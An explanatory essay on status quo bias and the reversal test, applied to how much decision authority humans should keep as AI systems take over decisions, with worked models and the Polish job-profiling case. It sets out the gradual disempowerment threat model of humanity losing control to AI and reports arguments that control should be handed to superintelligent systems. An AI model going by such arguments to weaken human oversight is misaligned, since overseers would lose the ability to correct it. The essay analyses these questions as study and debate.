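# Status quo bias, the reversal test and past levels of human control

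## Past levels of human decision authority and what they are used for

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in choices about money and services, and philosophers have since argued over whether it is always a mistake. The bias is relevant to artificial intelligence because software now makes, or helps to make, decisions that people used to make alone. People who worry about this change usually say that human control has "declined" or "eroded", which compares it with an earlier amount. That earlier amount may be worth preserving, or it may only be what people happened to have when the software was introduced. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a test for such questions in *The Reversal Test*, which challenges anyone who rejects both more and less of something to explain why the present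 amount is best.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly about handing human authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against any such handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a particular task.

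### Holding the power to decide, and using it

From 2014 to 2019 Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Officially the program only advised the staff. Part of the score came from an interview at a computer with fixed answers to choose from; the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2 per cent of people were placed in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

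Decision authority is the recognised and usable power to settle a matter, including the power to decide against a machine's recommendation. A caseworker who thinks an automated score has put a man in the wrong group has decision authority over his case if the rules let her move him and she has enough time and information to form her own view. If the rules stay the same but she has only eight minutes per file and no idea how the score was produced, her power is still recognised but hardly usable.

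A caseworker who checks every file and agrees with every score has as much authority to overrule scores as a colleague who overrules half of them. The number of overrulings is probably the easiest thing to collect, but it is a poor measure on its own, because a count of zero could come from a careful caseworker who agrees with the scores or an exhausted one who approves scores without checking them.

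Economists had met the same problem in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth $B$ to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. That is sensible of her, because picking blind could turn out much worse, and his favourite is worth on average a fraction $\alpha$ of hers. With $g_P(E)$ as the cost of informing herself, her expected payoff is

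$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The middle term covers the cases in which he has in effect chosen the project and she signs, although she always keeps the right to overrule him. If $E = 0.1$ and $e = 0.9$ (invented numbers), she picks the project herself 10 per cent of the time and signs his choice 81 per cent of the time. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows anything and no project goes ahead.

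In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload and urgent deadlines both move real authority towards the subordinate without changing anyone's formal rights. The model's subordinates are people with careers to look after, so it fits software only loosely. But the same arithmetic applies if a recommender usually has an answer and its overseer rarely has time to find one. The overseer then has little influence over the decisions they formally make.

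### A zero point, a default or a target

A historical level is the amount of decision authority that humans actually held in some field at a stated past date. For the Polish job centres, that date might be 2013, the year before profiling began. The law then gave priority to around 90 per cent of the unemployed, but there was money to help only a few of them (in 2011, fewer than 13 in 100 got a place on any employment programme), so staff had wide discretion over who got a place. That discretion seems to have been a by-product of a generous rule and a small budget.

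The most modest use of a past level is as a zero point for measuring change. If $H(t)$ is the amount of human authority at time $t$, on whatever scale, the change since 2013 is $H(t) - H(2013)$. Choosing 2010 as the base year instead shifts every reading by the same amount and doesn't affect the difference between any two later years. A researcher only has to state the base year and keep to it. They can use 2013 whether they admire that year's caseworkers or think them capricious.

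Deciding what to include in $H$ is partly a value judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation might fail, notes that any assessment of human influence involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. In the Polish case, for example, officials at the labour ministry made many of the choices built into the scoring, so much of the discretion that caseworkers lost went to other people. A scale that covers only the caseworkers therefore shows a fall in human decision authority, while one that covers the whole employment service might show very little change.

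A historical level can also serve as a default, the option that stands unless someone gives sufficient reason to depart from it. Anyone who wants caseworkers to decide less than they did in 2013 must then show why. This matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, because choosing the default then more or less settles the question. The choice therefore needs a defence, which could be that mistakes in one direction are harder to undo than mistakes in the other, or that the change itself is expensive. The fact that a level came first would need a good deal of further argument to justify making it the default.

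The burden can just as easily fall on those who want to keep humans in control. Mills describes a line of thought in which refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person does. Even a forecast can be treated as a default. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people in the industry agree on this future because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not necessarily because they think it is good. If it were inevitable, that would be a reason to prepare for it but not a reason to approve of it.

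A target level is the amount of decision authority that humans should have, for reasons that can be stated. Treating the 2013 level as a target is the most demanding way to use it, because it implies that less authority would be worse and that more would be no better. If more would be better, the target should be higher. Records of what happened in 2013 cannot establish either claim.

In ordinary talk, people mix these uses. "Caseworkers have lost a third of their discretion" is a measurement that also sounds like a complaint. Bostrom and Ord give the example of credit card companies, which lobbied to have the difference between the cash price and the card price labelled a cash discount instead of a card surcharge, presumably because customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount, even though the amount is the same. The choice of zero point determines what will look like a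 loss, and this may affect people's judgements, even though choosing a zero point is not a moral claim.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known argument that relies on a past level of human influence comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. The argument goes roughly like this:

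1. The large systems that people live under, such as economies and states, are at present roughly aligned with human interests. By and large they produce what people want.
2. Explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, do part of the work of keeping them that way. The rest is a side effect of dependence: these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work, for instance, has a reason to keep those citizens healthy and educated.
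3. As AI improves, it replaces that labour and thought. The dependence shrinks, and the explicit controls weaken as well.
4. Where a system already works against what people want, AI pushes it further in the same direction, and more efficiently.
5. Trouble in one domain spreads to the others. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural shifts change how people vote and spend.
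6. The loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

Nothing in this chain requires an AI system that rebels, or even one that disobeys its designers.

The alignment in step 1 is only rough. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI may amplify "existing misalignments with human preferences", so they do not assume that the starting point was good, and the historical record gives further reason to doubt that it was. The argument does not need that assumption, because its conclusion concerns an end state in which people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. That would be very bad whether the starting point was excellent or mediocre. The argument uses the past as a baseline and as some evidence that institutions' dependence on people was useful. It gives no reason to think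 that the amount of human authority in, say, 2020 was the right amount. People could end up with somewhat less authority than that, under better institutions, and all six steps could still describe a real danger, as long as the decline stopped somewhere.

The second step is the hardest to check. Nobody has observed a modern economy running without human labour, so the evidence that dependence on that labour keeps institutions honest is indirect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that all gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside the slow loss of human power. If progress stalls, or people notice what is happening and resist, step 3 need not lead to step 6.

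### Measuring a decline

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority. It also says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. According to the same paper, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to be able to tell whether a given use of AI augments people or displaces their influence, where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how well particular countermeasures work.

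Each of these measurements needs a different reference point. To separate augmentation from displacement, a researcher has to compare what people decide with AI to what they would decide without it, and the most convenient proxy for the latter is the level of human decision authority before AI. Labour's share of national income is a simple example. A reader can learn almost nothing about displacement from a figure of 50 per cent without an earlier figure to compare it with.

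A tipping point is different, because its place on the scale doesn't depend on where society started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches such a scale, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong effective influence, and allows for a case in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The past level shows only how far society has moved towards the danger. A countermeasure should be compared with what would have happened without it, so a policy that halves the rate of decline has worked even if human authority is lower at the end of the decade than at the start.

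Disempowerment can also be measured without a historical norm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their own values. By that standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS is not disempowered. The most common severe problem, that a conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, turned up in fewer than one in a thousand. Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

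Sharma and colleagues did need a starting date to look for a trend, though. In conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The researchers are cautious about the cause, since the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. The comparison makes sense even if the level of human autonomy in late 2024 was not ideal.

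### Two definitions of status quo bias

When someone wants people to keep making a decision that a machine could make, a critic may call this mere status quo bias. How damaging the objection is depends on which definition of status quo bias the critic means.

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". They mean the mistaken judgement that one option is better than another because it is the existing one. They set aside the case of a person who has grown fond of something, since fondness need not involve any error. This definition makes the charge serious but hard to prove, because a critic must show that people's preference for what they have is mistaken, not just that it exists.

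Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, drops irrationality from the definition of status quo bias. He defines it as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs "because it is the status quo", where "because" refers to the person's motivation, and leaves open whether the preference is rational. He also suggests a way to detect it. Suppose someone prefers that caseworkers, not a program, sort the unemployed, and then learns that a program has been doing the sorting for twenty years. If her preference vanishes, that is good evidence that it was status quo bias in Nebel's sense. She may or may not have been unreasonable, because there could be a deeper reason to keep a thing that applies only while the thing exists. If her preference survives, perhaps because she thinks a jobseeker should be able to argue with whoever decides, it was probably never status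 quo bias under either definition.

Nebel's version is the more useful one for human decision authority because it lets people agree that a preference relies on the status quo before they argue about whether it should.

Neither definition ties the bias to the level of human control that held before AI, because the status quo is whatever exists now. If software has ranked an office's files for five years, that is the status quo, and the bias would work against anyone who wants to return to the old way. Nebel also points out that different outcomes can be the status quo in different respects. For example, a Coca-Cola drinker may be more attached to the brand than to the taste. In the same office, a person may still sign every decision, as before, even though the ranking now determines nearly all of them. Whether human control is the status quo there depends on whether control means signing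 decisions or in effect making them.

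## The reversal test: how it works and where it fails

To show that a preference for the status quo is a mistake, a critic would normally have to show that some alternative is better. Nobody can do that rigorously for large social changes, because nobody can predict the long-run consequences or say with confidence how good they would be. Bostrom and Ord point out that people deciding whether to marry or back a major reform face the same problem and settle it partly by intuition. Their reversal test is a way to check these intuitions without first finding the right answer.

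### The test and the reasoning behind it

The reversal test applies to a quantity that could be higher or lower than it is now. If someone thinks that raising it would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they have to explain "why our position cannot be improved" by changing this quantity. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

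Someone who rejects both directions seems to be saying that the present value is a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Imagine a graph with the quantity along the bottom and the goodness of the consequences as the height, so that the curve looks like a range of hills. The local optima are the hilltops. Almost everywhere else the ground slopes, and one of the two directions leads uphill. In symbols, if $V(x)$ is how good things are when the quantity has the value $x$, a small step $h$ changes that by about

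$$V(x+h) - V(x) \approx h\,V'(x).$$

Unless the slope $V'(x)$ is zero, a small change in $x$ makes things better in one direction and worse in the other. $V$ has only a few local maxima across a wide range of possible values of $x$, so it would be surprising if the actual value were at one of them.

A quantity's current level is more likely to be the best one if something has pushed it in that direction. A heated house could be at almost any temperature, but it is comfortable because someone set the thermostat. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) therefore ask where the current level of a human trait came from. They answer that it came from evolution, upbringing and social pressure, which are largely unguided by what people value. They claim only that a level nobody chose is unlikely to be the best one by the standards people would use if they did choose, not that it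 is random or useless.

Their main example is serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. In one experiment, people who took the antidepressant citalopram, which raises serotonin, became less willing to endorse killing one person to save several. The philosopher John Harris, who usually defends human enhancement, and his co-author Sarah Chan thought this made moral judgement worse, and treated it as an objection to using drugs to improve morality. Kahane and Savulescu reply that if more serotonin makes judgement worse, the obvious conclusion is that people should have less of it, and researchers already know how to lower it. Everyone has some serotonin, so anyone who opposes both raising and lowering it has to argue that the existing level is right.

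### Raising and lowering human intelligence

Bostrom and Ord devised the test for a debate about intelligence. They imagine a medically safe and affordable technology, such as genetic engineering, that makes people cleverer. Opponents worry that cleverer people would get bored more easily, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons, or that enhanced people would oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether it would be good to safely make people *less* intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so, so most opponents have to explain why the present level is better than both a higher and a lower one.

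Reversing the question exposes a weakness in one common objection, even before anyone offers an explanation. Some critics whom Bostrom and Ord quote say that if all children became more intelligent, none would benefit, because the advantage lies in being ahead of the others. By the same reasoning, nobody would be worse off if all children became less intelligent. That is much harder to believe, because a less intelligent population would presumably be worse at curing diseases.

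Bostrom and Ord consider four ways an opponent could explain a preference for the present level. They accept that each could work for some quantities, but not for intelligence.

The explanation from evolutionary adaptation is that if a higher or lower value had been better, natural selection would have produced it. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord give several reasons to doubt it:

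- The environment has changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now that it is plentiful, while reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material matter much more than they used to.
- Some of the old costs have gone. A bigger brain needs more energy, which is now easy to supply, and caesarean sections have relaxed the limit that the birth canal placed on the size of a baby's head.
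- Evolution may never have found the better design, especially if it required several unlikely mutations at once.
- Natural selection favours reproduction, which is a different thing from a good life. Cruelty and plunder may have helped some of our ancestors to have more descendants.

Transition costs, the costs of moving from one arrangement to another, can justify keeping the current one even when another would be better. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. A more intelligent population would need new school curricula and perhaps new games, and might want more complicated tax rules. But schools rewrite their curricula anyway, and nobody would be forced to complicate the tax code. Bostrom and Ord add that these costs would come once, while the benefits would be permanent. They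 concede that nobody can add up all the costs and benefits exactly, so status quo bias could still affect how people weigh them.

Someone can also appeal to risk to defend the status quo without claiming that the present value is best. If the likely gains are small and the possible losses are huge, it may be prudent to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that the unknown consequences of greater intelligence could be very good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of technology. Greater intelligence might also help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics, so refusing it has risks too.

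The last explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that people should benefit those who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, the fact that cleverer people would have better lives is no reason to create them. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive today could benefit from a more capable younger generation, which might find more cures and look after them better in old age. The person-affecting case for enhancing people who already exist is stronger still. It would be foolish to eat lead paint and become slightly less intelligent, so anyone who denies that becoming slightly more intelligent would be good needs to explain why. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which might be bad for the original one. But children change enormously as they grow up, and few people think this is bad for them.

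The reply about adaptation seems the strongest of the four because it rests on known facts about how human life has changed. The reply about risk is weaker because an opponent who expects smarter people to build more dangerous weapons has also considered unforeseen consequences, and the example of *Australopithecus* doesn't show which of the two expectations is right.

### The poisoned water supply

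Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to deal with transition costs. In their example, a poison that will cause mild brain damage in the whole population gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it or find other water. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. It seems obvious that people should take it.

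Many years later the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so if people do nothing, they will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the poison came. With invented numbers, suppose average ability started at 100, the poison takes away 5 points and the therapy adds 5. Ability stays at 100 while the poison is there and then rises to 105. Someone who thinks 100 is the right level should want to stop the rise, perhaps by pouring more poison into the water. Almost nobody would want that. But leaving things alone has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to let ability rise, it is also good to give that population the therapy.

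The general form has two questions. Suppose that someone thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity and bad to lower it:

1. If some natural factor threatened to move the quantity, should people intervene to keep it where it is?
2. If that factor later went away, should people undo their intervention so that the quantity still stayed where it was?

If the answers are yes and no, there is a strong case for making the intervention even if no natural factor ever threatens to change the quantity, though other considerations could defeat that case. "The status quo" may mean either the present amount of the quantity or whatever happens if nobody acts, and the test works by separating the two. They usually coincide, but in the water story they differ once the poison leaves, and most people then turn out not to care very much about the amount.

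According to Bostrom and Ord, the answer to the second question already takes account of adaptation, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics, because it is a judgement about what would be best overall. That is true of adjusting to higher intelligence, such as rewriting the curricula, but less clearly true of the cost and risk of the therapy itself. By the time the poison leaves, people have paid for the therapy and watched it work safely for years, whereas a population that was never poisoned would still have to pay for it and find out whether it was safe. This difference hardly matters in the story, where the therapy is assumed to be cheap and safe, but for a real proposal it could be most of what the two sides disagree about.

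The double reversal test doesn't always favour change. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, vehicles and buildings would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord say there might be reason to give people growth hormone if something threatened to make them shorter, and to stop if the threat passed. In this deliberately unrealistic example, someone who wants height to stay the same gives consistent answers and has a good explanation.

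### Large changes, moral constraints and yes-or-no choices

Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large. A simple curve shows why. Suppose there is a single hilltop at $m$ and things get worse with distance from it, so that $V(x) = -(x-m)^2$. A step of size $d$ makes things worse in *both* directions whenever

$$|x-m| < \frac{d}{2}.$$

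The present value therefore only has to lie within a band of width $d$ around the top, not exactly at it. If the value was equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 units, the chance of its being inside the band is about 1 per cent for a step of 1 unit and about 20 per cent for a step of 20 (ignoring the edges of the range). So someone who rejects both a drastic increase and a drastic cut has much less to explain than someone who rejects every small adjustment. They might also be happy with a small adjustment.

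The test also applies only to claims about consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open that moral constraints, such as a duty not to impose a change on people without their consent, may forbid an action even when its results would be good. Someone who objects to enhancement on those grounds alone has made no claim about the best level of intelligence, so the test does not apply to their objection. If they also claim that enhancement would turn out badly, the test applies to that claim.

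Finally, the reversal test requires a quantity that varies by degrees. Moving to another city has no opposite to compare it with. For such choices, an article about the test on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, describes a different heuristic, which is to imagine the two options swapped. Someone thinking of moving imagines already living in the new city and asks whether they would move back. If they would stay put in both cases, they may be attached to whatever is already in place, although they may also just dislike moving and be happy in either city.

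### Clarke's revision

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke thinks that the test needs rewording and is useful in fewer cases than its inventors believed. He points out that people can only *attempt* to change something, and attempts can backfire, so someone can oppose an attempt in either direction without believing that the present value is a local optimum. Suppose a woman thinks that greater intelligence would be wonderful, but expects the available drug to damage more brains than it improves. She opposes both the drug and deliberately lowering intelligence because each would probably lower intelligence, even though she doesn't think the present level is the best one.

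Bostrom and Ord exclude her worry from their example by assuming that the technology is safe, which nobody can assume about a real proposal. Clarke also notes that, as far as he knows, no opponent of enhancement has explicitly distinguished the possible harms of successful enhancement from those of a failed attempt. The original test applies mainly to the harms of success.

Clarke next criticizes how much defenders of the status quo have to prove. Under the original wording, they must explain why the position *cannot* be improved, which sounds like a demand for proof that the present value is optimal. Clarke argues that they need only show that a change is more likely to do harm than good. This standard is much easier to meet, and fairer, since people rarely have to prove that nothing better is possible before they turn down a proposal.

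Read literally, though, the easier standard leaves out the size of the harms and benefits. A change with a 60 per cent chance of a slight harm and a 40 per cent chance of an enormous benefit is more likely to harm than to help, but could still be well worth making. The explanation from risk that Bostrom and Ord allow compares expected losses with expected gains, so they are closer to Clarke than their formal wording suggests. The best version probably combines the two and requires the defender of the status quo to show that attempts to change the quantity would do more harm than good in expectation.

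With both amendments, the test works roughly like this. Suppose someone thinks an attempt to change a quantity in one direction would probably turn out badly overall. If they also expect an attempt to change it in the opposite direction to turn out badly, they should explain why attempts to change this quantity are unlikely to improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

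Clarke argues that even the revised test cannot settle a disagreement about risks when both sides have only intuition to go on. The opponent says that the dangers outweigh the benefits, which counts as an explanation. The supporter has the opposite intuition, and the test provides no way to choose between them. Clarke uses the *Australopithecus* story to show how open such a disagreement can be. The tribe would probably live longer with modern intelligence, but he sees no good reason to think that its members would be happier. He cites evidence that people in pre-industrial groups who lead uncomplicated lives are at least as happy as people in industrial societies.

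A supporter of enhancement might respond that the opponent's intuitions about risk are themselves biased. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) makes this kind of case. It lists six biases that could turn people against enhancement, including a tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, and fewer that could make people too favourable to it, such as undue optimism about side effects. Clarke thinks that human judgement is subject to so many biases, conflicting and combining in unexpected ways, that any claim about their overall effect is speculative. He seems to be right, since the number of biases doesn't show how strong they are, and Caviola and colleagues themselves call their list incomplete and speculative.

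### Who has to justify what

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to being asked for an explanation at all. In most public debates, he says, people who want action have to produce the evidence. Those who wanted governments to respond to global warming, for example, had to show that it was real. In *If and Then* (2007), he accuses Bostrom and Ord of reversing this burden, so that people who decline to prepare for a speculative future have to prove that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists wanting equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

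Clarke replies that the comparison fails. Creationists ask for equal treatment and don't try to place a special burden on biologists. They also have to ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no comparable body of evidence that enhancement is wrong.

That refutes the comparison, but others have made the underlying complaint without it. *Limits to human enhancement* argues that anyone who claims to improve something should show that the change would make life better. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, finds it unclear which side should provide the evidence. He suggests that the tendency to resist change has survived because it protected people from untested ideas, so it may contain some wisdom even when nobody can explain the reasons.

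Much of this disagreement goes away if the burden falls only on people who have made a claim. Bostrom and Ord place it on those who have concluded that a change in *either* direction would be bad. Someone who says "I don't know whether more would be better, and you haven't convinced me" has not concluded this, so they have nothing to explain, and the supporter of enhancement still has to make a case for it. The test becomes relevant only once the sceptic claims that the change would make things worse.

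Nordmann also objects to the double reversal test, arguing that human beings live in history and are not collections of parameters that someone could optimise one at a time. Janhonen similarly holds that features of minds, societies and nature are so interconnected that examining a single variable may not reveal the value of an established pattern.

The objection weakens the argument that a local optimum would be a surprising coincidence, even though the test concerns *overall* consequences and so already counts any effect of intelligence on the rest of life. Suppose that value depends on how well two things fit each other, so that $V(x,y) = -(x-y)^2$, and that $y$ has adjusted over the years to match $x$. Changing $x$ alone in either direction then makes things worse, whatever value $x$ started from. Human height is like this, because people build doors and cars to fit human bodies. In such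 cases we should expect both directions to look bad, but some combination of changes may still do no harm or even be an improvement.

Interconnection can therefore explain a preference for the present value only if someone says what has adjusted to what. That is easy for height but much harder for intelligence, since Bostrom and Ord have already considered schools, tax rules and games and found little that would suffer from a change. Nordmann thinks they overlook approaches to ethics that concern neither consequences nor duties, and he would probably see this whole exercise as another example of that mistake. The reversal test cannot address that objection, or one based only on moral constraints.

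### Passing and failing the test

A person can pass the test by accepting the reversed proposal. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they have not designed. Bostrom and Ord take him to believe it would be better if parents had less influence over their children's traits than they have now. If so, he isn't defending the present amount of influence, and they say his view may pass, but passing would not show that he is right about enhancement.

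The other way to pass the test is to explain why a change in either direction would be bad. Bostrom and Ord mention the case of someone whose welfare is exactly average. Making that person better or worse off would make society less equal, so their current welfare is a local optimum for equality. This doesn't show that their welfare should stay the same, because a gain might be worth a little inequality. Someone who passes the test has removed one reason for suspicion, but they still have to defend the rest of their argument.

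Someone who fails the test has rejected both directions without giving a good reason. A good reason may still exist that they can't articulate or that nobody has discovered yet. As Caviola and colleagues say, bias alone doesn't make an objection unsound, since a biased person can still give a good argument. Nebel goes further and holds that some status quo bias is fully rational. Failing the test also doesn't show which direction would be an improvement. The slope argument makes it likely that one of them would be, but the person's opponents need separate evidence that it is the one they favour.

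Bostrom and Ord say the reversal test is meant to remove status quo bias, so if people's considered judgements change after they apply it, their earlier judgements must have been biased. That does not necessarily follow, because people may also change their minds when they notice a consequence they had overlooked. Caviola and colleagues suggest running experiments to find out whether judgements do change.

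A report on ageing by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which Bostrom and Ord discuss, is an example of an unfinished answer. The council had doubts about making human lives much longer. It also considered whether lives were already too long, and said it would not want to shorten them. It denied that the present lifespan was ideal but did not pursue the question further. The council may have had a good reason to oppose longer lives, such as the risks of trying to extend them, but it still needed to explain why that reason justified keeping a lifespan it did not consider ideal.

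## Applying the reversal test to human decision authority

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for a debate about intelligence, but near the end of their paper they apply it to control. Some critics of genetic engineering object that it would give the present generation too much control over the next. Bostrom and Ord point out that parents already influence what their children will be like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, diet and upbringing. Anyone who thinks more control would be bad should therefore consider whether it would be good for parents to have less than they do now.

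People's control over their institutions also comes in degrees, so the reversal test applies to it. People often defend a past level of control, which isn't status quo bias in the strict sense. But the reasoning behind the test still works, because a past level that nobody chose for good reasons is no more likely to be the best than a present one.

### Who has to explain themselves

In 2013, before profiling began, caseworkers in Polish job centres had wide discretion over who got a place on an employment programme. Would it be better for them to have more discretion, perhaps with the power to design a programme for one person, or less, perhaps with a fixed queue to follow?

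Someone who answers yes to either question passes the test at once, because they don't believe the old level was best. For example, a critic passes if they think the old caseworkers had too little discretion, or had so much that they played favourites.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq would accept less human authority than in the past, so his view does not reflect status quo bias. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that Huq examined the possible grounds for a legal right to have a human decide one's case, such as accuracy and dignity, and found them all too weak. He proposes a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He concedes that machines may do worse at some things, such as fundamental choices of value, but he may still be too optimistic about them.

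Anyone who wants caseworkers to have exactly as much discretion as they had in 2013 has to explain why. They could cite transition costs or the risk that reform backfires. They could also argue that the old division of work was the best one, which is sometimes true but may not stay true.

### A benefits office buys a better program

Suppose that a benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year. (The office and its numbers are invented.) It ranks the cases by difficulty, from $x = 0$ for the easiest to $x = 1$ for the hardest, with the cases spread evenly in between. Staff get 10 per cent of cases wrong, however hard the case is. A computer program gets a case of difficulty $x$ wrong with probability $ax$, so a lower $a$ means a better program. The office gives the easiest cases to the program and the rest to its staff. If staff decide a share $h$ of the cases, the expected number of errors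 is

$$E(h) = 100{,}000\left(0.1h + \frac{a(1-h)^2}{2}\right).$$

The term $0.1h$ comes from the staff. The other term comes from the program, which decides a share $1-h$ and gets those cases wrong with an average probability of $a(1-h)/2$. Errors are fewest when the program is exactly as likely as a person to get its hardest case wrong. That happens when $a(1-h) = 0.1$, so the best human share is

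$$h^* = 1 - \frac{0.1}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the office makes the fewest errors, 9,000, when people decide 80 per cent of cases. If people decide 70 or 90 per cent, it makes 9,250. A manager who rejects both more and less human authority than 80 per cent can therefore fully explain why, and the reversal test gives no reason to suspect bias.

Then the office buys a better program, with $a = 0.125$.

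| Share of cases that people decide | Errors with the old program | Errors with the new program |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 9,250 | 9,063 |
| 80% | 9,000 | 8,250 |
| 70% | 9,250 | 7,563 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| 0% | 25,000 | 6,250 |

The best human share is now 20 per cent. A manager who stays at 80 per cent makes 2,250 more errors than necessary, and would make fewer errors even by letting the program decide everything. The manager was right about 80 per cent for the old program, but the best share changes when the program does.

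The best human share can also rise again. If training halved the staff's error rate to 5 per cent, the best share with the new program would be 60 per cent, with only 4,000 errors. So the example shows only that the right amount of human authority depends on how good people and machines are at the time, not that it ought to keep shrinking.

A human decision may also have value in itself, apart from its effect on errors, perhaps because claimants are entitled to have a person answer to them. If that value is 0.02 of an error (the office would accept one more error to get 50 more human decisions), the best human share with the new program rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and the number of errors rises to 6,160. The value could also be negative. Huq argues that it may be humiliating to have a powerful stranger look over your failings and quickly rank you, and that an impersonal decision may be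 more dignified. If the value is −0.02 of an error, the best human share falls to 4 per cent.

To justify keeping the old 80 per cent, a human decision would have to be worth 0.075 of an error, or roughly one extra error for every 13 human decisions. Some people may well value human decisions that much, but they should then have wanted people to decide 95 per cent of cases under the old program. No fixed value makes 80 per cent the best share both before and after the change. This is a useful check on anyone who defends a historical level, because their reasons should also have recommended that level at the time.

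### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is the power to correct the system later. Suppose the government changes the benefit rules and the new program becomes as unreliable as the old one. An office where people make no decisions would go from 6,250 errors a year to 25,000, and might not notice for a long time. To recover, it would need people who know the work well enough to take over, and if it could never get them back, the mistake might be permanent.

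Adding a bonus for each human decision doesn't account for people's power to correct a program, because that power depends on *which* cases they see. In the example, staff who decide the hardest 20 per cent never see an easy case, so they wouldn't notice if the program started getting the easy ones wrong. They would learn much more from a few thousand easy cases picked at random. The office also needs someone with the right to switch the program off, which has little to do with how many cases people decide.

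The staff's error rate is unlikely to stay at 10 per cent either. They may get worse with less practice, or improve because they have more time for each case. The example also counts all errors equally, although wrongly stopping a disabled person's only income is much worse than paying someone a little too much. And it assumes the office knows in advance which cases will be hard for the program.

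### An experiment on dividing cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a similar problem by paying members of an online panel to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, also estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for instance, about 70 per cent of the statements with an estimate of 0.7 were true.

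In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements while seeing the model's estimate. When the estimate was 0.5, which is no help, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When the model was confident, they did worse than if they had copied it. The best policy was therefore to let the model decide alone when its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to let people decide the rest.

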